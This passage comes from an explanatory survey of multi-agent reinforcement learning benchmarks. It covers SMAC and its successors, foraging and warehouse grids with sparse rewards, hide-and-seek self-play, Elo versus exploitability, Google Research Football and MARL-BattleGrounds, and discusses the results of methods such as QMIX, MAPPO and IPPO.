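| High win rates, but well below agents with observations | `8m_vs_9m`, `27m_vs_30m` |
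| MAPPO fell short, but QMIX did well | `2c_vs_64zg`, `MMM2` |
| Neither method learned a good policy | `5m_vs_6m`, `3s5z_vs_3s6z`, `6h_vs_8z`, `corridor` |

Overall, open-loop agents did significantly worse than agents with observations. Still, a team of 27 marines could beat 30 without seeing any of them.

SMAC has too little randomness. Suppose that a battle always starts in the same state $s_0$ and that the next state depends only on the current state and the agents' actions, so that $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,\mathbf a_t)$. A team with deterministic policies will then play exactly the same battle every time, and its agents could get the same result by replaying a recorded list of actions. This is true even of the best possible team, so agents in such an environment lose nothing by ignoring their observations.

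SMAC comes close to this. The same units start in the same places every time, and the enemy always follows the same order. An agent that knows the time therefore knows roughly where every unit is, so partial observability hardly matters. The action mask may also help. If the open-loop agents kept it, "attack enemy 3" was available only when enemy 3 was alive and in range, which would have given them a little information about the battle.

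Ellis and colleagues confirmed the finding a second way by training another network to predict the team values that QMIX had learned. They hid every feature of the battle, so the network could rely only on how long the battle had lasted. For most of an episode, its typical error was still only 5 to 10% of the average value.

Learning to focus fire or hold a line by trial and error may be hard even when the solution is a fixed sequence, so the test doesn't show that the maps were easy. Three of the four maps in the last group were the ones that every method had almost always lost in 2019, so the hardest maps still required agents to react to what they saw. But a high average over the whole suite was weak evidence that agents could react in this way.

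### SMACv2

Ellis and colleagues made three changes in SMACv2:

- The program draws each unit's type at random at the start of every battle, from three types per StarCraft race. A team of five can therefore start in 243 different ways, even before anyone takes up a position.
- Starting positions are random too. Either the two armies start as mirror images on opposite sides, or the agents start in the middle with enemies along the four diagonals.
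- Units have the true sight and attack ranges of their type, with a minimum attack range of 2. In the original suite, agents could order attacks from the same distance whatever their weapon.

SMACv2 has 15 battles, five for each of the three races. Teams have 5, 10 or 20 units, and in two of each race's five battles the agents are outnumbered, by 10 to 11 or 20 to 23. Training and testing draw unit types with the same probabilities, so agents face new combinations of familiar units but never a new type.

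Open-loop agents could not learn a good policy on any of the new maps. After 10 million steps, agents with observations, trained by methods that had nearly solved the old suite, won about half their battles when the armies were equal and very few when outnumbered, especially at 20 against 23. QMIX was generally ahead of MAPPO, although MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training stopped. MAPPO and its independent counterpart IPPO performed almost identically, so seeing the full state during training seems to have helped very little. These results come from three seeds.

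Random starts force agents to use what they observe, but not necessarily to depend on what a teammate knows. Ellis and colleagues added a harder variant in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it. Every other agent has a probability $p$ of being able to see that enemy, and the recommended setting is $p=0$. Agents that can't see the enemy have to work out where to shoot from their teammates' behaviour. With six agents against five enemies, teams came close to solving several battles at $p=1$ but struggled at $p=0$, and raising $p$ to 0.5 barely helped.

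This variant also removes the action mask. When Ellis and colleagues left the mask in place, hiding enemies made little difference. They suggest that agents learned to favour attack actions heavily because the mask blocked any that were out of range.

In 2025, Tessera and colleagues trained IPPO on five-unit battles in the style of SMACv2 and found that recurrent agents did much better than reactive ones. This supports the claim that memory helps in the new battles, though in a 2026 audit the same group doubted that the redesign had made teammates' information more important. Even the successful agents' actions depended only moderately on what they saw and remembered. Their actions shared about 22% of the maximum possible information with their observations and about 33% with their memory.

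### SMAX and the cost of a battle

StarCraft is slow, and a single SMAC training run in 2019 took between 8 and 16 hours. Rutherford and colleagues wrote SMAX, an approximate copy of SMAC in JAX that runs on a graphics processor without the game. With random actions, the original `2s3z` runs at about 83 steps per second. One copy of the SMAX version runs at 540, and 10,000 copies in parallel reach 2.7 million. Training a single IPPO team was up to 31 times faster. This speed makes it much easier to run more seeds and maps, which would address some of the problems that Gorsane and colleagues found.

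SMAX includes both the original SMAC battles and random ones like those in SMACv2, but its units move differently and its enemy follows a different script, which Rutherford and colleagues describe as less exploitable. Scores from the two suites are therefore not comparable, and the ranking of methods can also change. On SMAX, MAPPO did significantly better than IPPO, and both beat the Q-learning methods. Ellis and colleagues had found that QMIX was generally ahead on SMACv2 and that there was no real difference between MAPPO and IPPO. The experiments also used different code and training budgets, so it is unclear how much of the reversal is due to the battles.

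Researchers now often use SMAX in place of the original. *Oryx* (2025) tests learning from recordings on random battles with 5 to 30 units. *GARDEN* (2026) replaces the usual reward for damage with automatically generated reward programs, and measures success by a separate reward that is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) uses a random battle of ten units and three of the old battles in which the agents are outnumbered. One of these is `3s5z_vs_3s6z`, where the best methods won only 2% of their games in 2019.

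Hawili, Altmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *MARL-BattleGrounds* that SMAX units differ only in numbers such as health and range, so winning depends mainly on micromanagement. Their game has teams of five with distinct roles, such as a healer who cannot attack. After 40 million game steps, a recurrent IPPO team lost to all three of the game's scripted opponents. After 250 million, it won 579 of 600 games (96.5%) against them on maps it had not trained on.

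### Teamwork without an opponent who answers

The learned tactics look like teamwork. On SMAClite's version of `3s5z`, the agents killed the enemy stalkers first, and wounded units stepped back so that healthier ones would draw fire. On `corridor`, the agents formed a line that kept the zerglings in front of them. On `3s_vs_5z`, the weakest stalker learned to stand behind the other two, even though it was trained with IQL, which uses no centralized training.

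Whether these agents rely on one another is less certain. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) argues that the return on suites like SMAC combines individual skill, conventions formed in training and real dependence on teammates. For example, five agents that each shoot the weakest enemy in view will usually focus their fire on the same target, even if none of them pays attention to the others. An open-loop team's whole plan is a convention. If one marine came from another training run, its sequence of moves might not fit with the rest, and no one could adjust.

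As for competition, a fixed enemy is part of the environment, like the frozen opponents in the particle world. The agents only have to find a good reply to its script, even one with an obvious weakness, because the enemy will never adapt to exploit it. In the marine example, focusing fire turns certain defeat into victory against an enemy that spreads its shots. The same plan loses to an enemy that also focuses its fire, which a win rate against the first enemy doesn't show.

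Learned policies can be sensitive to much smaller changes than a new enemy strategy. Michalski and colleagues moved their trained teams from SMAClite into the original SMAC, where the enemy follows the same order but details such as the timing of attacks differ. These differences cut the return by more than half on both `3s5z` (from 20 to 8.96) and `corridor` (from 20.25 to 4.48). They emphasise that all the teams still did better than at the start of training, which suggests that the two versions require some of the same skills.

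SMAX lets both armies learn, which would have taken a lot of extra engineering in StarCraft. Playing against another learner is a different test from beating a script. Even in *MARL-BattleGrounds*, where learned teams compete in a tournament, an expert human beat the winner.

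## Sparse rewards in foraging and warehouse grids

Two grid environments from the University of Edinburgh reward agents only for completing a task. In Level-Based Foraging (LBF), the task is to collect food, which may take several agents, and in the Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE), it is to deliver a shelf. By contrast, SMAC agents receive a reward for every hit, and most particle-world agents get feedback at every step. Papoudakis and colleagues released LBF and RWARE as maintained, open-source suites alongside their comparison of nine methods because they thought multi-agent research had too few tests of exploration.

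### Level-Based Foraging

Pieces of food lie at random places on a grid, and every agent and every piece of food has a level. At each step, an agent moves one cell, stays put or tries to load food from a neighbouring cell. Loading works only if the levels of the agents trying to load that piece add up to at least the level of the food. Agent $i$ then receives

$$r_i=\frac{F}{\text{sum of all food levels}}\times\frac{\ell_i}{\text{sum of the loading agents' levels}},$$

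where $F$ is the level of the food and $\ell_i$ the level of the agent. The rewards of the whole team add up to 1 if it clears the grid.

Suppose agent A has level 1, agent B has level 2, and the grid holds one level-3 food item and one level-1 food item.

| Who tries to load | Food | Reward for A | Reward for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B alone | Level 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B together | Level 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
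| A alone | Level 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A and B together | Level 1 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

If each agent keeps its own reward, the agents need each other to collect the larger piece of food and compete for the smaller one. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a two-player game of this kind, with five pieces of food on a 9×9 grid. Papoudakis and colleagues gave all agents the same reward, which removes the competition.

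Failed attempts aren't penalised as they are in the penalised pursuit games, so agents have no reason to avoid trying, but they rarely succeed by chance. If A and B are both next to the level-3 food and each picks one of its six actions at random, they load together once every 36 steps on average. Food that needed three agents would take 216 steps, and food that needed four would take 1,296, even if every agent stayed next to the food.

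A task's name gives its settings. For example, `15x15-4p-3f` has a 15×15 grid, four agents ("players") and three pieces of food. Adding "2s" limits an agent's view to two cells in each direction, and "c" means that all the agents are needed to collect each piece of food. None of the methods Papoudakis and colleagues tested learned a "c" task with three or more agents.

### The Multi-Robot Warehouse

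In RWARE, robots carry requested shelves from storage to a goal at the bottom of the warehouse. A robot can turn left or right, move forward, load or unload a shelf, or do nothing. It sees only the 3×3 square around itself. Its observation has 71 numbers. Eight describe its own position, heading, load and whether it is on a path, and seven describe each of the nine cells in view.

Each delivery pays 1, and nothing else pays anything. Before a robot earns its first reward, it has to:

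1. find a requested shelf, which it can recognise only from the same cell or a neighbouring one;
2. move onto the shelf's cell and load the shelf;
3. carry the shelf along the corridors, because only a robot without a load can pass beneath other shelves, as *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains;
4. get past any robots in its way and reach the goal without putting the shelf down.

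After delivering a shelf, an agent must return it to an empty storage place, for no reward, before fetching another. Each delivery also triggers a new request for a randomly chosen shelf.

Episodes last 500 steps. By default, there are as many requested shelves as robots. "Hard" tasks have half that number of requested shelves, and "easy" tasks have twice that number. The "tiny" warehouse is 11 by 11 cells, and the "small" one is 11 by 20. "Tiny 4p" means four robots in the tiny warehouse.

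Rewards are rare in the warehouse. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Warehouse Automation*, a student course project by Allman, Thang and colleagues (2025), two robots acting at random in the tiny warehouse averaged a return of 0.05, or one delivery every 20 episodes (10,000 steps).

### Nine methods on 25 tasks

Papoudakis and colleagues compared MARL methods on six repeated matrix games, four particle-world tasks, five SMAC battles, seven foraging tasks and three warehouse tasks. They used EPyMARL, their extension of an existing MARL codebase, so that the methods shared as much code as possible.

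The nine methods were IQL, IPPO, VDN, QMIX, MADDPG, MAPPO, COMA, IA2C and MAA2C. IA2C is an independent actor-critic method that resembles IPPO but uses each batch of experience for only one update. MAA2C adds a centralised critic to IA2C. COMA also has a centralised critic, which is used to compare the reward expected from an agent's action with the reward its other options would have brought on average if its teammates had acted the same way.

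In each environment, the researchers tuned every method by grid search on a single task, with three seeds per combination of settings. They used the best combination on the environment's other tasks and ran the final experiments with five seeds. On-policy methods, which learn only from fresh experience, trained for 20 million steps in the particle world and in foraging, and for 40 million in SMAC and the warehouse. Off-policy methods, which can reuse stored experience, trained for a tenth as many steps. The table shows the best average return during training on one task from each environment.

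| Method | Training | Particle-world Tag | SMAC `MMM2` | Foraging `15x15-4p-3f` | Warehouse Tiny 4p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Off-policy | 22.18 | 13.69 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| VDN | Off-policy | 24.50 | 18.49 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| QMIX | Off-policy | 31.18 | 18.40 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| MADDPG | Off-policy | 12.50 | 3.96 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| COMA | On-policy | 8.72 | 6.95 | 0.17 | 1.16 |
| IA2C | On-policy | 17.44 | 10.70 | 0.99 | 26.34 |
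| IPPO | On-policy | 19.44 | 11.37 | 0.98 | 31.82 |
| MAA2C | On-policy | 19.95 | 10.37 | 1.00 | 32.50 |
| MAPPO | On-policy | 18.52 | 17.78 | 0.96 | 49.42 |

No method was best on every task. QMIX led on Tag and was almost level with the best on `MMM2`, but it came last on both of the grid tasks shown. In Tiny 4p, the four robots trained with MAPPO made a delivery about every ten steps, while those trained with QMIX made less than one delivery every three episodes. Testing only on the particle world and SMAC would not have revealed this weakness.

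Papoudakis and colleagues attribute MADDPG's poor results to the approximation it needs for discrete actions, and COMA's poor results to very noisy estimates. In the penalty game, all nine methods earned a reward of 10 per play when mismatches carried no penalty. With a penalty of 25 or more, they all earned only the safe reward of 2, at least when the agents shared a network.

Parameter sharing helped most where rewards were rarest. In the small warehouse with four robots, sharing a network raised MAPPO's score from 13.78 to 27.00 and IPPO's from 5.78 to 19.78. On an easier foraging task, `10x10-3p-3f`, it made almost no difference to either. Sharing may help in the warehouse because a robot with its own network learns only from its own deliveries, which are rare.

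### Why value decomposition starved

VDN and QMIX learn by moving the team's estimated value towards a target,

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{\mathbf a'}Q_{\mathrm{tot}}(\boldsymbol\tau',\mathbf a'),$$

the latest reward plus the discounted value of the best next joint action. If $r$ is always zero, a network that outputs zero everywhere fits the data perfectly. All actions then look equally good, and there is no value to divide among the agents. When a delivery finally arrives, VDN raises the terms of all the robots, including any that were only blocking a corridor. It takes many more deliveries to correct that mistake. Papoudakis and colleagues concluded that value decomposition needs sufficiently frequent rewards.

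However, IQL doesn't decompose anything, and it did about as badly in the warehouse. A more likely shared cause is how these three methods explore. They choose a random action with a probability that fell from 1 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 steps of the warehouse experiments. At the rate Allman and colleagues measured for two robots, even completely random play would produce only about five deliveries in that time. The on-policy methods draw their actions from the policy and get a small bonus for staying unpredictable, so they can keep exploring until they find rewards.

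Allman and colleagues found that QMIX learned nothing in two million steps with default settings. They then reduced random actions more gradually, over five million steps, and trained for 20 million steps with larger batches and a larger replay buffer. With two robots in the tiny warehouse, QMIX scored 3.25, compared with 0.14 in the earlier study. Because they changed several settings at once, it is unclear which one mattered. The new score is also far below the 21.16 that MAPPO had reached on this task.

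Better exploration also helps in foraging. Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Conditionally Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had QMIX agents choose their actions one after another during training. Each agent got a bonus for actions the team had rarely tried in combination with the actions earlier agents had chosen. This raised the average return over training on `15x15-4p-3f` from 0.19 to 0.41 without changing how QMIX divides the team's value.

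Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues (2023), in *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained five value estimates per agent and directed exploration to actions for which the estimates differed. The estimates soon converge for walking across an empty grid, which brings the same reward whatever the partner does, but continue to differ for loading heavy food, whose reward depends on the partner, so the agent keeps trying to load it. Over 21 tasks in four environments, this improved QMIX by 539% on average, VDN by 47% and independent Q-learning by 60%.

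More samples alone may not be enough for QMIX to succeed. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025), QMIX still scored zero on the hard version of Tiny 4p after 40 million steps, while QPLEX, another value-decomposition method, averaged 11.73.

### When independent learning is enough

On `15x15-4p-3f`, the independent method IA2C scored 0.99 and its centralised counterpart MAA2C scored 1.00. Every agent in this task sees the whole grid, so a centralised critic adds little. Agents can also do well without any plan, because if each one heads for nearby food and keeps trying to load it, several will often end up at the same piece and load it together.

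IQL is also independent but scored only 0.54. Papoudakis and colleagues think its stored experience becomes outdated, which makes well-coordinated behaviour hard to learn. Their evidence suggests that independent learning can be enough when agents see what they need and learn from their partners' current behaviour.

In the warehouse, where agents see less, comparing IA2C with MAA2C shows what a centralised critic adds. The comparison is unusually clean because the two algorithms ended up with identical settings there.

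| Warehouse task | IA2C | MAA2C |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny 2p | 8.18 | 8.38 |
| Tiny 4p | 26.34 | 32.50 |
| Small 4p | 6.54 | 10.30 |

The critic made almost no difference with two robots. It seemed to help with four, although the confidence intervals overlap in Tiny 4p. Papoudakis and colleagues explain that four robots often get stuck in the narrow passages, while two rarely do.

MAPPO's larger lead over IPPO is harder to interpret because the grid search selected a recurrent network for IPPO and a reactive one for MAPPO, so the two differed in more than their critics. The highest warehouse score therefore came from robots without memory, despite their 3×3 view. Each robot's observations always include its own coordinates and whether it is carrying a shelf, so it could patrol a fixed route until it finds a requested shelf and then head for the goal.

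In foraging, MAA2C also did slightly better than MAPPO on most tasks. To find out why, Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues reran the foraging and warehouse tasks with ten seeds in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (2023). At every test step, they copied the environment, made one agent do nothing in the copy and measured how much reward the team lost. In the earlier example, both agents score 0.75 when they load the level-3 food together, because neither could load it alone, and 0 when they load the level-1 food together, because either could.

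By this measure, MAA2C agents contributed more equally than MAPPO agents. Contributions were less equal when agents had separate networks, which is consistent with the benefit of parameter sharing. Equal contributions might be a result of good learning as much as a cause of it, but the measure can show when one agent contributes little, which the team's return can't.

### Budgets and tuning

All four off-policy methods failed in the warehouse, but they had only a tenth as many steps as the on-policy methods, so the table of results can't show how the methods rank after equal experience. The extra steps were quick to simulate. Papoudakis and colleagues ran 10,000 steps of random actions in 2.5 seconds in the foraging task `15x15-4p-3f` and in 8 seconds in the warehouse task Tiny 4p.

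On the foraging task `15x15-4p-3f`, MAA2C's published average return over its 41 tests was 0.92, while QMIX averaged 0.08 over its entire two million steps. If MAA2C's tests were evenly spaced from the start, five of them came within its first two million steps. No return can be higher than 1, so those five must have averaged at least 0.3, even if the other 36 were perfect. MAA2C was therefore ahead over the same amount of experience, and its longer training can't explain the whole gap.

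The same calculation is inconclusive for the warehouse. MAPPO averaged 40.17 in Tiny 4p and peaked at 49.42, so it could have earned nothing in its first four million steps and still averaged up to 43. COMA barely learned in the full 40 million steps, so a large budget alone was not enough. The comparison doesn't show whether a large budget was necessary.

Tuning on one task per environment is a more serious problem for the value-based methods. A method that hardly ever earns a reward gives the search little information for comparing settings, so the choice may come down largely to luck. The foraging search used `15x15-3p-5f`, where IQL, VDN and QMIX earned no more than 0.17 in the final runs even with the chosen settings, while IA2C reached 0.89. The warehouse search used Tiny 4p, where none of the three reached 1. In both environments, a full grid search over the listed settings has 192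 combinations for either a Q-learning or an actor-critic method, so the searches were fair in size.

The search also tried only two periods for reducing random actions, 50,000 and 200,000 steps, both much shorter than the five million that Allman and colleagues later used. The results of 49.42 and 0.30 therefore compare MAPPO, tuned successfully on that exact task, with a version of QMIX that the search had little chance of improving. They are good evidence that QMIX fails in the warehouse with ordinary settings, but much weaker evidence about value decomposition in general.

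### Recent results on the two grids

Simple foraging tasks no longer separate strong methods. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) tests three methods: MAPPO; MAT, which uses a transformer to generate the agents' actions in sequence; and MAM, which uses a state-space model instead. All three score a perfect 1.000 on `8x8-2p-2f-coop`, but their average returns over ten seeds differ much more in the warehouse.

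| Warehouse task | MAPPO | MAT | MAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny 2p | 10.58 | 17.26 | 17.79 |
| Tiny 4p | 25.45 | 28.31 | 29.28 |
| Small 4p | 11.23 | 18.60 | 16.98 |

MAPPO's 25.45 in Tiny 4p is about half the 49.42 from the older comparison. The newer experiments use a JAX version of the warehouse and report a different kind of score, so the drop doesn't mean MAPPO got worse.

Results also vary greatly between runs. MAPPO's 95% confidence interval in Tiny 2p is 4.43 to 16.73, even with ten seeds. *LOD* (2025), which gives each robot its own reward, finds very large variation over five seeds and attributes it to the rarity of rewards. One run may happen to make a delivery early and learn from it, while another goes millions of steps without one.

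Some researchers make rewards more frequent during training. *LLM-ALSO* (2026) has language models design extra rewards for foraging, then removes them for testing so that agents can't score well just by collecting them. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) adds a bonus of 0.01 when a robot first picks up a requested shelf, a hundredth of the reward for delivering it.

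That study mainly tests whether warehouse robots can work with unfamiliar partners. It trained ten teams with IPPO and ten with its own method, SRPO, on the easy version of Tiny 4p, then combined robots from different runs without further training. SRPO robots did much better than IPPO robots with unfamiliar partners and no worse with their own training partners. IPPO robots may have learned conventions, such as which side of a corridor to keep to, that only their training partners shared.

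*Coordination Matters* (2026) looks for such problems within a single team. In foraging, it counts failed attempts to load and cases where agents fail to load at the same time. In the warehouse, it counts moves that the program cancels because robots get in each other's way. Two teams with equal returns can differ widely on these counts. For example, two warehouse teams may each make 20 deliveries, one with almost no blocked moves and the other with many. Adding robots would probably hurt the second team more.

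## Learning teams against learning teams

SMAC's scripted enemy never changes, so a team that has learned to beat it has nothing more to learn from it. When both teams learn, each improvement by one gives the other a new problem to solve. Researchers usually arrange this through self-play, in which agents train against current or earlier copies of themselves, so they tend to face opponents of about their own level. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used self-play in a game of hide-and-seek and tracked the strategies that appeared.

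### Hide-and-seek

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated space with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents can move, grab an object in front of them and lock it in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees other agents and objects only if they are in a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks the view. An episode lasts 240 steps. The seekers can't move for the first 96 steps, which gives the hiders time to prepare, and nobody earns reward during that period.

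From then on, every hider gets a reward of 1 at each step if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Apart from a penalty for going too far outside the play area, there are no other rewards, so agents aren't directly rewarded for touching a box or a ramp.

If any hider is seen, the whole team loses the point. If each hider stayed out of sight 80% of the time, independently of the others, a lone hider would average 0.6 points per step, while a team of three would average only 0.02.

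The agents went through six stages.

| Stage | Side that adapts | Strategy | Episodes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | Hiders flee and seekers follow | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders | Push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers | Move a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there | About 110 million |
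| Box surfing | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders | Lock every box before building the fort | Later still |

Each strategy became useful only because of an earlier one. For example, dragging the ramps away would have wasted the hiders' time before the seekers learned to climb them. Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end with ramp defence. Box surfing works because the simulator lets agents move themselves even when they aren't touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box can grab it and move it across the floor.

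The default setup needed 132.3 million episodes (31.7 billion steps) and 34 hours of training to reach ramp defence. Learning never converged with batches a quarter of the default size. The centralised critic mattered much more than in most of the cooperative suites. When the critic received only the agent's own observations, agents trained with the same computing budget never got past ramp use.

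Random walls also mattered, because without them the agents reached only four stages, or two if each side had just one agent. With the walls, one hider and one seeker still went through all six stages, so the sequence is evidence of what competition can produce, not of teamwork.

The evidence of teamwork is that hiders shared the work, often bringing separate boxes to the building site. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. These gains are modest for two or three times as many agents, although there are never more than nine boxes to lock.

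Agents took on clearer roles in a variant of the game in which the seekers collected food and three hiders protected it. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a fort around the food. Instead, two hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase. The third followed at a distance, then fetched a box to wall the seekers in once its teammates were out of the way.

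### Why reward stops measuring progress

Like the number of touches in Simple Tag, the training reward shows which side is ahead but not how good either has become. If all the hiders are out of sight for exactly half of an episode's 144 scored steps, both teams get a total of 0, whether they are beginners or experts. A team's reward can also fall while it is learning something useful. The hiders' reward kept dropping after they discovered surf defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

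Baker and colleagues therefore tried to measure skill outside the game. They took trained hide-and-seek agents, reset the last layer of their networks and trained them further on five new tasks. They compared these agents with agents trained from scratch and with agents first trained to explore through rewards for reaching rarely visited states.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
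|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the explorers |
| Lock and return | Find and lock a hidden box, then go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each marked site | Slightly better than both |
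| Shelter construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as training from scratch, but slightly slower |

For object counting, the researchers kept the agents' networks fixed and trained only a new output for the answer.

These differences are small, and most of the tests used only three seeds. Agents from the running-and-chasing stage, which had not yet learned to use tools, did about as well on the two building tasks as agents from later stages. But performance on lock and return improved with each stage, by 20% in total, so the agents seem to have carried over memory and navigation more than building skills. All five tests involve a single agent, so they don't measure how well the hiders worked together.

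### Elo ratings and exploitability

Another way to measure progress is to have many policies play one another. An Elo rating, which comes from chess, gives each player a number $R$ such that the difference between two players' numbers predicts their results:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A rating shows whether a new policy does better than older ones, which the training reward can't show. A lead of 200 rating points corresponds to winning 76% of games. Baker and colleagues point out that a higher rating doesn't show whether the policy learned a new skill or refined an old one.

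A single number also works well only if strength is transitive. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a two-player game as transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Rock, paper, scissors is not transitive. Suppose self-play starts with a policy that always plays rock. The best reply is to always play paper, the best reply to that is scissors, and the best reply to scissors is rock again. Each new policy beats its predecessor every time, but after three rounds of training the agent is back where it started. According to *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), plain self-play assumes that a policy that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones.

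Exploitability measures something different, the most that any opponent can win against a policy. In a symmetric game where one player's gain is the other's loss, it is

$$e(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}u(\pi',\pi),$$

where $u(\pi',\pi)$ is the average payoff to an opponent $\pi'$ who plays against $\pi$. The table compares the two measures for four policies that all play one another, with an average rating of 1,200.

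| Policy | Result against the policy above it | Elo rating | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | – | 1,200 | 1 |
| Always paper | Wins every game | 1,200 | 1 |
| Always scissors | Wins every game | 1,200 | 1 |
| Each move a third of the time | Breaks even | 1,200 | 0 |

All four policies break even overall, so they have the same rating, but only the last is safe against an opponent who studies it. However, the last policy never gains an advantage over anyone. Against an opponent who always plays rock, it breaks even, while "always paper" wins every game. A policy with low exploitability is therefore hard to beat, but not necessarily good at beating weak opponents.

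Researchers test a policy in a large game by freezing it and training a challenger against it, as Littman did in grid soccer, because they can't search every possible opponent. The challenger's winnings are a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, since a better challenger might win more. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, reports both Elo ratings and a separate exploitability test for agents in *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark built on competitive video games.

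Training against a pool of earlier versions helps prevent cycles. In the example, a pool of rock, paper and scissors plays each move a third of the time, so no single reply can beat it. The pursuers and evaders in MatrixWorld likewise stopped forgetting and relearning skills when they practised against all past opponents.

### Google Research Football

In *Google Research Football*, Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues (2019) showed that strength can be far from transitive in a much larger game. Their simulator models eleven-a-side football, including offsides, fouls, yellow and red cards and player fatigue. A match lasts 3,000 steps. The basic reward is 1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. An optional reward gives 0.1 the first time the team has the ball in each of ten zones leading to the opponent's goal. The built-in opponent follows written rules, and a difficulty setting changes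 how fast it reacts and makes decisions.

The researchers trained agent A against the built-in opponent at medium difficulty, then froze A and trained agent B against it. The table shows average goal differences over five repetitions, with standard deviations.

| Match | Goal difference |
|---|---|
| A against the built-in opponent | 4.25 ± 1.72 |
| B against A | 11.93 ± 2.19 |
| B against the built-in opponent | −0.27 ± 0.33 |

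If these margins added up, B would beat the built-in opponent by about 16 goals, but the two were roughly level. B had learned to exploit weaknesses in A that the built-in opponent didn't share. The experiment also shows that A's exploitability is at least about 12 goals per match, although A had looked strong against the only opponent it had trained against. The cross-pairings in the particle world were an early sign of this problem, but with much smaller differences.

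By default, however, the learning agent controls only one player at a time and a simple script moves the teammates, so the full matches don't test learned teamwork. Kurach and colleagues at first let the agent choose which player to control when defending, but removed this option because policies used it to return control to the script.

Researchers can also have a single policy control several players, which avoids the difficulties of separate agents. In a practice scenario with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, a policy that controlled one attacker scored 0.38 on average after 5 million steps, while one that controlled all three scored 0.26. After 50 million steps, the policy with one attacker scored 0.68 and the policy with three scored 0.86. Controlling more players made learning slower at first but seemed to allow better play in the end.

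*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) notes that users can run a team with a single controller or separate agents, and can choose built-in or trained opponents. These choices make results harder to compare. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) found no standard settings or shared measures for multi-agent football. It proposes standard settings and adds an online leaderboard and software for self-play with a population of policies.

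### MARL-BattleGrounds

MARL-BattleGrounds, which Hawili and colleagues introduced in October 2026, gives each agent on a team of five a different job. The game has 52 maps with pillars and walls that block sight and attacks. Each kill earns the killer's team one point, or two if the victim was near its own starting edge. Dead agents return after a few steps. A team wins when it has at least 20 points and more than its opponent. A game still undecided after 300 steps is a draw.

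| Class | Health | Normal action | Special ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mage | 80 | 13 damage from a distance | 50% more damage for five steps |
| Warrior | 200 | 8 damage up close | Rushes at an enemy, stuns it for one step and slows it |
| Hunter | 100 | 6 damage from the longest range, with a slight slow | Stuns an enemy for four steps, but any further damage frees it |
| Rogue | 100 | 12 damage up close | 36 damage, a brief stun and a slow, and halves the target's healing |
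| Priest | 100 | Heals 8 | Heals one ally completely |

An agent can use its special ability only once every 30 steps, so timing matters. Suppose a boosted Mage attacks an enemy Hunter while the enemy Priest heals the Hunter. The Mage also makes itself and nearby allies hit 15% harder, so its five boosted attacks do about 112 damage. The Priest restores 40 health, and the Hunter survives with 28. If a Rogue next to the Mage uses its special ability during the same five steps, it adds about 41 damage and the Hunter dies. If the Rogue attacks ten steps later, the Priest has already fully healed the Hunter.

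### What a longer budget changed

Hawili and colleagues trained six methods on 42 of the maps and kept five for validation and five for the final test. In 60% of training games, a team played against its current self. In another 20% it played against one of its 12 newest saved copies, in 15% against one of six fixed learned teams, and in 5% against one of two scripted opponents. They kept a third scripted opponent out of training.

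After 40 million game steps, all six methods still lost to the scripted opponents, by 1.7 to 12.5 points per game. The methods first won half their games against them after 51 to 166 million steps. At 250 million steps, recurrent IPPO won 579 of 600 games against them on the test maps. Researchers who stopped training at 40 million steps would have concluded that none of these methods could beat a good script.

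Recurrent IPPO had trained against two of the three scripted opponents, so only 200 of those 600 games were against one it had not trained against. It won at least 179 of those 200, since it failed to win only 21 games in total.

In the first tournament, the six learned teams and three scripted ones played 200 games per pairing. Recurrent IPPO had the highest Elo rating, 1,441. Excluding draws, a team with that rating should win about 80% of its games against a team with the average rating of 1,200. All six learned teams ranked above all three scripted ones.

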